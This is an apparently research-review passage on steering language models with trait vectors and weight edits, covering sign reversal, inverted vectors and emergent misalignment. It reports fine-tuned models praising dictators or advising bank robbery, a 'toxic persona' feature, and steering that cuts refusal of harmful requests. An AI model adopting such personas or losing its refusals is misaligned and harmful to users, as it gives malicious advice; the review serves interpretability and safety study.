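Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient, and then fell. This fits the single peak that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for most words. Coherence fell as the coefficient rose, and averaged 49 out of 100 for steered replies, compared with about 88 when the model was prompted for the same behaviours instead.

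For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model (91 against 88), and the same was true for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71 against 69). But steering scored much lower for stock characters such as pirates (67 against 89) and for public figures such as Marie Curie (51 against 89). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but is less effective at supplying knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life.

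Across the 50 behaviours, the size of the gap between the positive and negative examples had essentially no correlation (−0.05) with how well steering worked. This is another measurement taken before steering that failed to predict its effect.

Feng and colleagues got smoother results with their ten vectors for the poles of the Big Five. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that for nine of the ten, personality scores rose almost linearly with the coefficient, with an R² above 0.94. The scores could still peak at coefficients larger than those they tested. In one example, steering with the "outgoing" vector minus the "solitary" vector raised extraversion by 1.13 points. Adding the "inventive" vector to the "outgoing" one raised it by the same amount, so the subtraction may not have contributed much.

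Izawa and colleagues measured how much adding or subtracting each of six traits damaged the replies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Strong steering made replies incoherent in either direction, but coherence fell sooner and more steeply when they added a trait than when they subtracted it. They attribute the difference to how unusual the replies are, since a chatbot rarely writes anything extremely evil but often writes neutral replies. In Qwen, perplexity, which measures how improbable the replies are under the unsteered model, got worse by similar amounts in both directions. This is closer to what the theory of the α² term would suggest.

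Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at coefficients that made the replies incoherent. A researcher who checked only MMLU could wrongly conclude that the steering was harmless.

Izawa and colleagues reduced the damage by steering only three attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. This gave the best balance of trait control and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons. They also ablated the heads in Qwen that contributed most to the traits. The trait score fell sharply even though the prompt encouraged the trait, while ablating random heads had no such effect. Ablation is better evidence than steering that the model uses these heads to express the traits.

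### Subtracting a change to the weights

The same trick works on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose fine-tuning turns a model with weights θ into one with weights θ*. The difference is called a task vector:

τ = θ* − θ

Adding τ to the original weights θ reproduces the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it gives θ − τ, a model whose weights have moved equally far in the opposite direction. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtraction lowers it from 0.50 to 0.47. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) introduced these operations. Perin and colleagues recount that researchers have used addition to give a model new behaviours, subtraction to suppress behaviours, and sums of vectors to combine several edits.

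A task vector includes everything fine-tuning changed, not only the trait. A later version, contrastive weight steering, fine-tunes one copy of the model on replies that show the trait and another on replies that avoid it, then takes the difference between their weights. This cancels the changes the two copies share, much as a difference-of-means vector cancels what two sets of activations have in common.

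Perin and colleagues also devised a method that needs no fine-tuning. They take a steering vector s and change a weight matrix W inside the model:

W′ = W + α s qᵀ

When the matrix receives an input x, the edit adds α(q · x)s to the output. Ordinary steering adds the same αs for every input, but here the size of the added term depends on the input. The edit uses a q for which q · x is positive for the average input. If q · x were negative for a particular input, subtracting the trait would add it instead.

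The next table compares all four methods with the sign reversed. As before, the scores are for replies to prompts that encourage the trait.

| Model and trait | No edit | Activation vector | Task vector | Contrastive weights | Training-free edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95 | 59 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama, hallucination | 98 | 79 | 26 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92 | 54 | 32 | 25 | 15 |
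| Qwen, evil | 70 | 13 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 80 | 39 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 65 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Negated weight changes usually suppressed traits more than negated activation vectors did, sometimes by a wide margin. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the training-free weight edit changes 6 to 17 layers while activation steering used one. But when Perin and colleagues ran both at a single layer with the same range of coefficients, the weight edit still gave a better balance between trait scores and MMLU, so the number of layers can't fully explain the difference.

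Suppressing a trait sometimes greatly reduced a model's accuracy in maths. After negated contrastive steering against hallucination, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 77% to 0.3%. Qwen's fell from 79% to 16% after the edit against evil. The largest drop from a training-free edit was 6 points.

Subtracting the training-free edit also made both models make things up less than they normally do, even though the prompt encouraged them to. Llama scored 2 for hallucination, compared with 17 for the unedited model with no trait prompt, and Qwen scored 0, compared with 11. The edit therefore did more than cancel the prompt, which would only have returned the models to their usual level. But hallucination has no clear opposite, and a low score doesn't show whether the models answered more accurately or just answered less.

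### What a judge can miss

A lower trait score means very little if the model can no longer write coherently. In the same experiments, Steer2Edit, another method for turning steering vectors into weight edits, reduced Qwen's hallucination score from 80 to 34. But the replies were gibberish, with a coherence score of 0.09 out of 100, and accuracy on MMLU was 24%, about what guessing achieves.

A model can also score well on coherence after steering has damaged its abilities. When negated contrastive steering cut Qwen's maths accuracy to 16%, the judge still rated its replies 87 for coherence. Experiments therefore need a trait score, a coherence score and a test of ability, since a good result on one doesn't rule out a sharp drop on another.

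The method is also partly circular, because the judge that scores the steered replies is often the one that selected the examples for the vector. If it scores rudeness as evil, the vector will contain rudeness, and the judge will count the resulting rude replies as a success. Subbiah and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues' judge agreed well with people on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but later studies have used similar judges for dozens of other traits.

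Trait scores also depend on the choice of questions. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Qwen-2.5-7B's extraversion scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across different sets of questions about that trait, so a 10-point effect on one set could easily look different on another.

All of these experiments used open models, because steering requires access to the activations. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use. When Izawa and colleagues looked at models with 12 and 30 billion parameters, the heads that controlled style were spread over several layers instead of being mainly in one.

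### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested a much wider range of traits. Their list of 53 covers how a model might behave as a therapist, a schoolteacher or an agent carrying out tasks, plus 19 general traits such as sarcasm and optimism. They tested Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and sorted the traits into three groups:

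- **Natural** traits score at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gain at most 10 points from it.
- **Steerable** traits start below 70 and gain at least 10 points.
- **Intractable** traits start below 70 and gain at most 10 points, or the model won't produce usable examples of them.

In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were intractable. These counts leave out evil for gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write examples of it. An evil vector from a fine-tuned version still affected the original model, so the "intractable" label may reflect the limits of the extraction method more than those of the model.

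The natural traits were mostly ones developers would want. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and ethical, were natural in both models. Six of the 17 therapist traits were natural in both models, and all six were among the seven rated as desirable by a psychologist who hadn't seen the results. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models don't normally show, such as exaggeration and hallucination.

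Zeng and colleagues didn't test reversal in their audit, because they used only coefficients from 0 to 2.5. They also didn't compare their results with those from random vectors, and gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the models tested. When it judged a third model on three traits, its scores followed much the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's.

The natural group is partly a product of the scale. A trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points, so a small gain doesn't show that its vector is weak. These traits would be well suited to testing subtraction, because their scores have plenty of room to fall. Researchers could subtract the "patient" vector from a model that is already patient, then ask separate judges whether the replies had become impatient or just less patient.

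### Steering several traits at once

Trait vectors can interfere with each other, so adding several does not reliably produce every trait at full strength. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at the same layer with a coefficient of 2.5. In 64 pairs, neither trait lost more than 20 points from its best individual score. In 67, one trait dominated. In the other 40, both lost more than 20 points.

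All 40 of these failures were among the 120 pairs of steerable traits, and none were among the 51 pairs that included a natural trait. Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors, but there may be a simpler explanation. A natural trait scores above 70 without steering, so it can remain present even if its vector has no effect, whereas two steerable traits both depend on steering. Adding two vectors at full strength also usually moves the activation further than adding one, and the extra distance may contribute to the failures.

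Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining two style vectors, including adding them at different layers and making them perpendicular first. Every method lowered the average trait score, by 16 to 40 points. Rescaling the vectors to the same length and averaging them kept the replies most coherent, but one style often dominated the other. With four vectors, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested styles.

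Subtracting several vectors together can reduce a trait more than subtracting its own vector alone. When Perin and colleagues subtracted the activation vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy together, Llama's scores for those traits fell to 17, 56 and 28, compared with 59, 79 and 54 when they subtracted only the matching vector. The combination also cut maths accuracy from 77% to 55% in Llama and from 79% to 6% in Qwen.

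These results suggest that subtracting each vector suppresses more than the trait it is named after. The training-free edits are more direct evidence. Subtracting the hallucination edit from Llama cut its evil score from 95 to 26, and in Qwen it removed evil as completely as subtracting the evil edit did. The vectors may partly encode a tendency to follow extreme system prompts, in which case subtracting any of them would make the model less likely to follow such a prompt.

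The effect wasn't mutual, since subtracting the evil edit from Llama lowered hallucination only from 98 to 94. As in Raj's experiment, the angle between two vectors can't explain a one-way effect. But the hallucination edit covered 17 of Llama's 32 layers and the evil edit only six, so some of the difference may be due to the number of layers edited.

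## When the sign is wrong or the flip fails

Averaged over many replies, adding a trait vector usually strengthens the trait and subtracting it usually weakens it. But many individual replies can still move the other way, and some vectors have the opposite effect even on average. An explanation of why subtracting a vector can reverse a trait should also account for these failures.

### Inputs that move backwards

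Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each question separately. They used two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, and 40 sets of multiple-choice questions covering personas, sycophancy, truthfulness and AI risk. Each question has one answer that shows the trait and one that doesn't. For each question, they steered with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the log-odds of the answer that shows the trait, and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended. They call questions with a negative slope, where the vector works backwards, anti-steerable.

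Every trait had some questions with negative slopes, and for several traits almost half were negative. An average can hide this. If six questions have a slope of 2 and four have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, so the vector appears to work.

The answer letters, which had nothing to do with the traits, were part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the examples they used to build the vectors, so that A and B each stood for the trait half the time, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The easier letter was B on one set of questions about corrigibility and A on a set about self-awareness. Many sets also had a lot of variation that the letters and the choice between "yes" and "no" couldn't explain.

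Later papers credit Tan and colleagues with different figures for the share of inputs that move backwards. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* gives 3% to 50%, while Azizi and colleagues give 30% to 50%. Tan and colleagues themselves summarize the share as almost 50% for several question sets. The range of 3% to 50% appears in a follow-up by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which used 36 of these sets and only the Llama model. About a third of all inputs in the follow-up moved backwards. Unlike Tan and colleagues, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues counted an input as moving backwards if adding the vector once lowered the log-odds of the trait, regardless of the effect of subtracting it.

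A minimum of 30% is therefore too high for individual traits. That figure is closer to the average over all 36 sets. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports averages between 29% and 43%, depending on how the researchers wrote the example prompts.

A vector that shifts the trait the wrong way on half of its inputs has no consistent effect, so its sign isn't the problem. Reversing it would correct those inputs but break the rest.

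### How an average hides disagreement

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the examples used to compute a vector. When the examples come in pairs, the difference-of-means vector equals the average of the differences within each pair. Each difference is an arrow from the activation without the trait to the activation with it. The table shows two sets of four arrows in a two-dimensional space.

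| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow 1 | (2, 1) | (5, 4) |
| Arrow 2 | (2, −1) | (5, −4) |
| Arrow 3 | (3, 0) | (−1, 3) |
| Arrow 4 | (1, 0) | (−1, −3) |
| Average arrow | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Mean cosine similarity with the average arrow | 0.95 | 0.23 |

Both sets average to the same steering vector, (2, 0), so you can't tell them apart from the average alone. Every arrow in set A points roughly the same way as the vector, but the last two arrows in set B point slightly against it. In those two cases, adding the vector moves the activation further from the one that shows the trait.

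Across the 36 question sets, steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs backwards when the arrows agreed more closely with their average. The same was true when the two groups of activations were more clearly separated along the vector. In the six sets that were easiest to steer, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved backwards, depending on the type of prompt, compared with about half in the six hardest.

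Braun's thesis also compares the lengths of the arrows with the length of their average. When arrows point in different directions, they partly cancel, so the average is shorter than a typical arrow. In the sets that were easiest to steer, the arrows were about twice as long as the average, and in the hardest sets they were more than four times as long. If all the arrows in a set had the same length, a ratio of 2 would mean that the cosine between an arrow and the average was 0.5 on average, or an angle of about 60 degrees. So even a vector that steers well may be only a rough summary of its examples.

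Agreement among the arrows isn't enough to make a vector steer well, though. Braun and colleagues tried seven types of example prompt, some of which included an instruction to show or avoid the trait. These instructions made the arrows agree more closely, but none of the seven types steered consistently better than the others. A likely reason is that the instruction adds the same text to every pair, so the arrows may point the same way because of the instruction more than the trait. This matters for trait vectors because the pipeline Chen and colleagues introduced also relies on instructions. The result comes from multiple-choice questions on one model released in 2023, so it needs testing on free-form replies.

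### Vectors that detect a trait but suppress it

A vector can also work backwards on average while detecting its concept very well. Torop, Masoomi and Dy call these inverted steering vectors in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They studied attention heads and computed a difference-of-means vector for each one. An inverted vector meets three conditions:

- **Detection:** text with the concept scores higher along the vector than text without it.
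- **Opposite effect:** the model shows more of the concept when researchers subtract the vector than when they add it. The size of the effect is the highest average score under subtraction minus the lowest under addition.
- **Consistency:** the concept score falls fairly steadily as the coefficient rises from negative to positive.

Only coefficients that leave the model able to answer properly count, so a vector can't qualify just by breaking the model.

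Torop and colleagues looked for inverted vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They tested five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, refusal, truthfulness and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). They steered every head that detected a concept well, one head at a time, with more than 40 coefficients between −200 and 200. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they picked the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones, then remeasured all 90 on new questions. One inverted vector, for wealth-seeking in Qwen, had a detection score of 0.97 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but every increase in its coefficient made the model less inclined to seek wealth.

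Those 90 vectors were chosen as the strongest cases, so they don't show how common inversion is. The table shows how common it is in Gemma, using a fuller count. It covers all five concepts combined and includes vectors with an effect of at least 0.3 and an absolute rank correlation of at least 0.8 between coefficient and score.

| Where the vector acts | Vectors that detect the concept | Strongly inverted | Strongly regular |
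|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 42 | 52 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | 0 | 9 |

Among heads with a strong effect, knowing that a vector detects the concept predicted which sign to use barely better than chance. The second row is more relevant to most of the trait experiments, because researchers usually add trait vectors to a layer's output, which is the residual stream. Inverted vectors were rarer there, and the strongest had an effect of only 0.25. Inversion is therefore a serious problem for steering individual heads but probably a minor one for ordinary trait vectors, although the count covers only one model.

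An inverted vector separates its examples well, but its average effect is backwards, so reversing the sign fixes it. In contrast, the backward inputs that Tan and colleagues found are exceptions to a vector's average effect. Braun and colleagues found more of these exceptions when the vector separated its examples poorly.

### What happens in later heads

Adding a head's vector always raises that head's own score for the concept, so Torop and colleagues looked at heads in later layers that also detect the concept. Regular vectors usually raised the scores in these later heads, while inverted vectors usually lowered them, as if the concept were missing from the text. They measured the scores at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so the later heads weren't just responding to a changed answer.

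Torop and colleagues computed how much each later head's score changes per unit of the coefficient, relative to how much that score normally varies between questions, and averaged the results over the later heads. A positive average suggests a regular vector and a negative one an inverted vector. This rule correctly classified 82% of the 90 vectors. They present the pattern as a symptom of inversion, not its cause.

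Torop and colleagues used the rule to correct a well-known method, Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the heads that best detect a concept and gives them all the same sign. Any heads with inverted vectors then work against the rest. The researchers reversed the sign only for heads with a negative average. They then tried to promote and to suppress each of the five concepts in each of the three models, and an AI judge scored the replies. The correction improved 27 of the 30 results, by 0.9% to 138%. The largest gain was for corrigibility in Gemma, and the three results that did not improve were all in Qwen.

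Setting the signs with the rule, which uses only activations, improved free-form replies. This is good evidence that inversion isn't an artifact of multiple-choice questions.

### Sharp directions

Azizi and colleagues proposed a different explanation for steering failures, based on how sensitive the later layers are to small changes in the steering vector. They measure this sensitivity by the curvature of the loss, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the target word. In effect, they nudge the vector slightly forwards and backwards along some direction and see how the loss changes.

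Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no nudge, 1.30 after a nudge of 0.1 forwards, and 1.10 after a nudge of 0.1 backwards. The slope is (1.30 − 1.10) / 0.2 = 1, and the curvature is (1.30 + 1.10 − 2.00) / 0.1² = 40. The curvature is large because the loss rises both ways. If the two losses were 1.01 and 0.99 instead, the slope would be 0.1 and the curvature zero. Azizi and colleagues call directions with large curvature sharp and those with very little curvature flat. They average the curvature over 12 prompts and treat the 15 sharpest directions as troublesome.

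They tested sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they steered with only the sharp part of each vector, scaled up to full length, the model favoured the wrong word on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. They say in the introduction that the standard difference-of-means vector also had the wrong sign at most layers on three of the four tasks. Their detailed results support a narrower claim, with the wrong sign for sycophancy in all three models, for refusal in Qwen and Llama, and for toxicity only in Llama.

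Removing the sharp part improved free-form replies in all 25 tests. For example, Qwen normally refused 78% of harmful requests. Adding the standard refusal vector should have raised the rate, but lowered it to 36–44%, depending on the layer. With the sharp part removed, the vector raised the rate to 88–98%.

Azizi and colleagues suggest that sharp directions pick up surface features such as wording and format. If those features happen to correlate with the opposite of the intended behaviour, the vector will point the wrong way. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly.

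### Was the sign really wrong?

There are reasons to doubt the claim about wrong signs. Random vectors also favoured the wrong word on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, which overlaps heavily with the range for sharp directions. The paper's measure may explain why. It is defined as the probability of the right word minus that of the wrong word after steering, without subtracting the gap that existed before. If Azizi and colleagues computed it this way, a vector that did nothing would seem to steer backwards whenever the model already gave the wrong word a higher probability. Some of the wrong-sign results are also tiny, such as a probability difference of −0.006 for refusal at one layer of Qwen.

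Reversing the vector is a better test, because a vector with the wrong sign should work when reversed. The next table gives refusal rates for two cases that Azizi and colleagues classify as inverted. The last two columns split the change, in percentage points, into the part that reverses with the sign and the part that doesn't.

| Model and layer | No steering | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Reverses | Doesn't reverse |
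|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 10 | 78% | 44% | 68% | −12 | −22 |
| Llama, layer 14 | 62% | 24% | 38% | −7 | −31 |

Adding the vector and subtracting it both lowered refusals, and most of the effect didn't depend on the sign. For sycophancy, subtracting the vector gave worse results than adding it in six of ten cases. These failures seem to come more from general damage to the model than from vectors pointing the wrong way. We'd expect such damage if the second-order term were large.

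Two other experiments on the same layer of Qwen suggest that the refusal vector had the right sign at smaller coefficients. Adding it with a coefficient of 1 raised mistaken refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 16%. Subtracting it with a coefficient of 3 cut refusals of harmful requests from 94% to 24%. The tests in the table used a coefficient of 5. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different prompts and counted refusals differently, but the simplest explanation is that a coefficient of 5 was too large.

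Sensitivity explains well why useful coefficients lie in a narrow range, why both signs can do harm, and why removing a small part of a vector can help so much. It explains backward inputs less convincingly. Even the flat part of the vector, at its best layer, favoured the wrong word on 25% to 71% of inputs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Disagreement among the arrows is also a separate problem, because it is already present in the activations before the later layers process them.

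Curvature also doesn't explain the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found. Curvature changes the score in the same direction for positive and negative coefficients, but an inverted vector's score falls steadily as the coefficient increases across the whole range, which requires a slope with the wrong sign.

### Detection is not control

These failures all come from how researchers make the vector. A difference of means captures whatever correlates with a trait in the examples, whether or not it causes the trait. A running air conditioner is a good sign that the day is hot, but turning it up cools the room. Similarly, if an attention head's output counteracts cruelty, that head might be most active when the text is cruel. Its activations would then be a very good sign of cruelty, but adding more of that activity would make the reply kinder.

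Torop and colleagues don't show that their inverted heads work like this, but a study of arithmetic mistakes found something similar. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) examines cases in which a model writes the wrong sign, plus or minus, but otherwise calculates correctly. In Qwen-2.5-72B, layers 75 and 78 push towards a minus sign whichever sign is right. Layer 77 pushes towards a plus, most strongly when the model is about to write one. When components oppose each other like this, it would be risky to infer a layer's effect from when it is active.

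The same study shows that a flip can fail even when the researchers have found the right place and the right sign for the direction. Agarwal and colleagues found that five models settle on a plus or minus sign mostly in the last quarter of their layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting a single direction there corrected 13 of 14 new calculus errors where the model had wrongly written a minus. Random directions had no such effect. But the subtraction also turned some correct minus signs into plus signs, because it pushes every case toward plus.

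In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the same method corrected almost nothing. About 15 layers of Phi-4 help to write the sign, and it typically led the alternative by 17.8 in log-odds, making it about 54 million times as likely. Changing one direction wasn't enough to overcome that. Across the ten combinations of model and task, the success rate ranged from 4% to 93%. A mathematical sign is a much simpler target than a trait because it is a single token with a known right answer. If researchers can't predict from its location whether a sign will flip, they will probably find it at least as hard to predict whether a trait such as kindness will.

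### Calibrating the sign

Researchers can treat the coefficient's sign and size as settings, choosing the values that work best on some prompts and confirming the result on prompts they haven't used yet. This is a good solution for a practical user with an inverted vector. The check on later heads also reduces the time and money needed. For 128 heads, Torop and colleagues report that the check takes 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 127 hours, plus $166 for an AI judge, to generate and score replies for every head.

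Calibration can't find one sign that works for every input when a vector moves half of them backwards. The right sign may also depend on the steering strength, as it seems to in the Qwen refusal tests, so researchers need to choose the two together. A setting that works in one context may fail in another. Tan and colleagues found that vectors were usually less effective when the prompt contained new instructions, and transferred better when the model already behaved similarly in both settings.

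Further training can also make a vector out of date. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning on maths problems. In both versions, a probe perfectly separated activations on reasoning questions from activations on factual questions. But the difference-of-means directions in the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45. Nabi didn't steer with either direction, so it is unclear how well the old one would still steer the retrained model.

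If a model stores kindness as a direction, and kind text lies towards the positive end, then adding the vector should make replies kinder. Researchers can therefore predict the sign before steering the model. If they instead choose the sign by watching what the model does, kinder replies are no longer evidence that the model stores kindness this way. A random vector with a consistent effect on kindness would pass the same test, because either adding or subtracting it would make replies kinder, and researchers would choose whichever sign did.

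The evidence still supports the weaker claim that reversing a vector reverses its effect. Inverted vectors support it as well as regular ones do, because the model's behaviour changes steadily with the coefficient in both cases. The claim requires only a fairly constant rate of change, so it can hold even if the vector isn't the model's own representation of the trait and the opposite direction doesn't represent the trait's opposite.

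Researchers can still test the stronger claim if they predict the sign before looking at behaviour, as in the check on later heads. They could also calibrate many random vectors the same way as the trait vector. If the trait vector then changes the trait much more than the random ones, for the same loss of coherence, calibration alone can't explain its success.

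## Fine-tuning that moves a model along a trait direction

Steering changes a model's activations only while researchers apply it, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects last. If a model already has a direction for cruelty, fine-tuning might change its character just by moving its activations along that direction. This could explain a strange result from 2025, in which training a model to write insecure code also made it recommend crimes.

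The explanation consists of three claims: the direction exists before the fine-tuning, the fine-tuning moves activations along it, and this movement causes the new behaviour. All three can be true without the training having reversed a trait, though it is easy to confuse movement along a direction with reversal.

### Trait vectors during pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text, before later training turns it into a chatbot. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. A model at this stage doesn't follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex, who either had the trait or avoided it, and let the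 model write what Alex would do. They then computed a difference-of-means vector in the usual way.

The first vectors that worked came from 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The traits may have had directions earlier, but the model couldn't yet write coherently enough for anyone to compute them. Steering towards evil reached full strength very early, while steering towards humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

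Vectors from pretraining also steered the finished chatbot, which had gone through three more stages of training. Of these stages, training on pairs of better and worse answers weakened the evil and sycophancy vectors most, but they still worked. The effects weren't large. In one comparison on the pretrained model, adding an evil vector raised the average score from about 2 to 14 out of 100.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. This is much higher than the near-zero similarity of random vectors, but a step along an early vector is still mostly perpendicular to the final one. A vector can evidently steer a trait without being very close to the model's current direction for it.

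The "evil" vector also covers several kinds of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, label the passages behind each vector with four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister:

- harm as a means to an end;
- attacks on people who threaten one's self-image;
- harm that moral ideals seem to justify;
- sadism, or harm for pleasure.

The second and third were rare throughout, partly because of how the researchers wrote the prompts. Sadism became more common early in training. Two vectors with the same label can therefore represent different mixtures, which makes it hard to name one opposite for all of them. The opposite of sadism might be compassion, while the opposite of a person who harms others only when it benefits them might just be someone with scruples.

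Most of this held in a second model, Apertus-8B, where sadism also grew. But evil vectors extracted before Apertus had been pretrained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chatbot. This exception matters because evil is the trait most relevant to what follows.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers, such as praising dictators, to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect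 largely disappeared, so the code itself can't be the whole cause.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They made datasets of 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any of the wrong-answer datasets made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, the model answered "Rob a bank" when asked for ways to make money quickly.

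Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and this too produced emergent misalignment. Because the reward is only a number, the model couldn't have picked up malice by imitating the style of someone else's answers. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify and may already be represented in the model.

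### The "toxic persona" feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the model as it was before chat training. Their method had three steps:

1. Measure each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features that rose most.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these features and keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
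3. Tune the strength for each one so that no more than 10% of replies are incoherent, and keep the ten strongest.

Wang and colleagues named the feature with the largest effect "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from war criminals, villains and other morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active when users asked the model to play a character without rules. Adding its direction to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

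A further experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why training on bad car advice would strengthen this feature. They steered the original model towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every incorrect-advice dataset and got worse on almost all the correct ones. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a feature the model already has, which may be easier than learning thousands of wrong answers separately. A character who gives bad car advice might also recommend robbing banks, so strengthening the feature brings out the character's other behaviour too.

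The toxic persona feature was also a good warning sign, because it became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers on the test questions. However, the ten features were the strongest of 1,000 candidates, so their large effects don't show that features usually matter when fine-tuning makes them more active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ran a similar search in Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models. Only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment, and how much more active a feature had become didn't predict how well it steered the model. Steering with the most effective feature, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of coherent replies misaligned, while no fine-tuned model in the study exceeded 35%.

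### Similar directions in differently trained models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the direction with a difference of means instead of a dictionary. They took a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that narrow fine-tuning had misaligned, and subtracted its average activation on aligned replies from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this vector to the original Qwen made it misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) recount in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that Soligo and colleagues then ablated the vector from the misaligned model and from two others with the same starting point. Wang and colleagues report that ablation made the misaligned models more aligned.

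A vector from one fine-tuned model could therefore improve others, which suggests that training had moved the models in similar directions. Nadaf measured this in three published models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After removing the movement common to all of them, the sharing index for their activation shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. But all three models started from the same chatbot, so the similarity may be partly specific to that chatbot.

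In a partial replication, Drake and Eberstadt trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice and then ablated its own misalignment direction. The share of misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it at about 22%. Ablating at every layer lowered it to 3.1% but made the replies less coherent. The direction clearly affects this model's bad behaviour, but they could remove only about half of the misaligned answers without damaging coherence.

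Ablating a direction found in a model trained on insecure code didn't reduce the medical model's misalignment. This result fits less well with the idea that all misaligned models share one direction.

### Removing the direction during training

Nadaf extracted the direction from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, because ablating a direction after fine-tuning can't show whether it was there beforehand. Nadaf ran the model on the same response, word for word, after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the speaker as careful. Since only the prompts differed, any difference in the response's activations had to come from them.

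Nadaf repeated this with many responses about code, medicine, finance and sports, and for each area kept the four directions that best captured the differences. Four directions define a subspace, just as two define a plane. The overlap between the areas' subspaces averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. About 82% of what the areas' subspaces shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

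The table gives the share of misaligned answers in Nadaf's main experiments.

| Intervention | Without it | With it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the subspace to the original model | 0.0% | up to 45.4% | no misalignment (random vector) |
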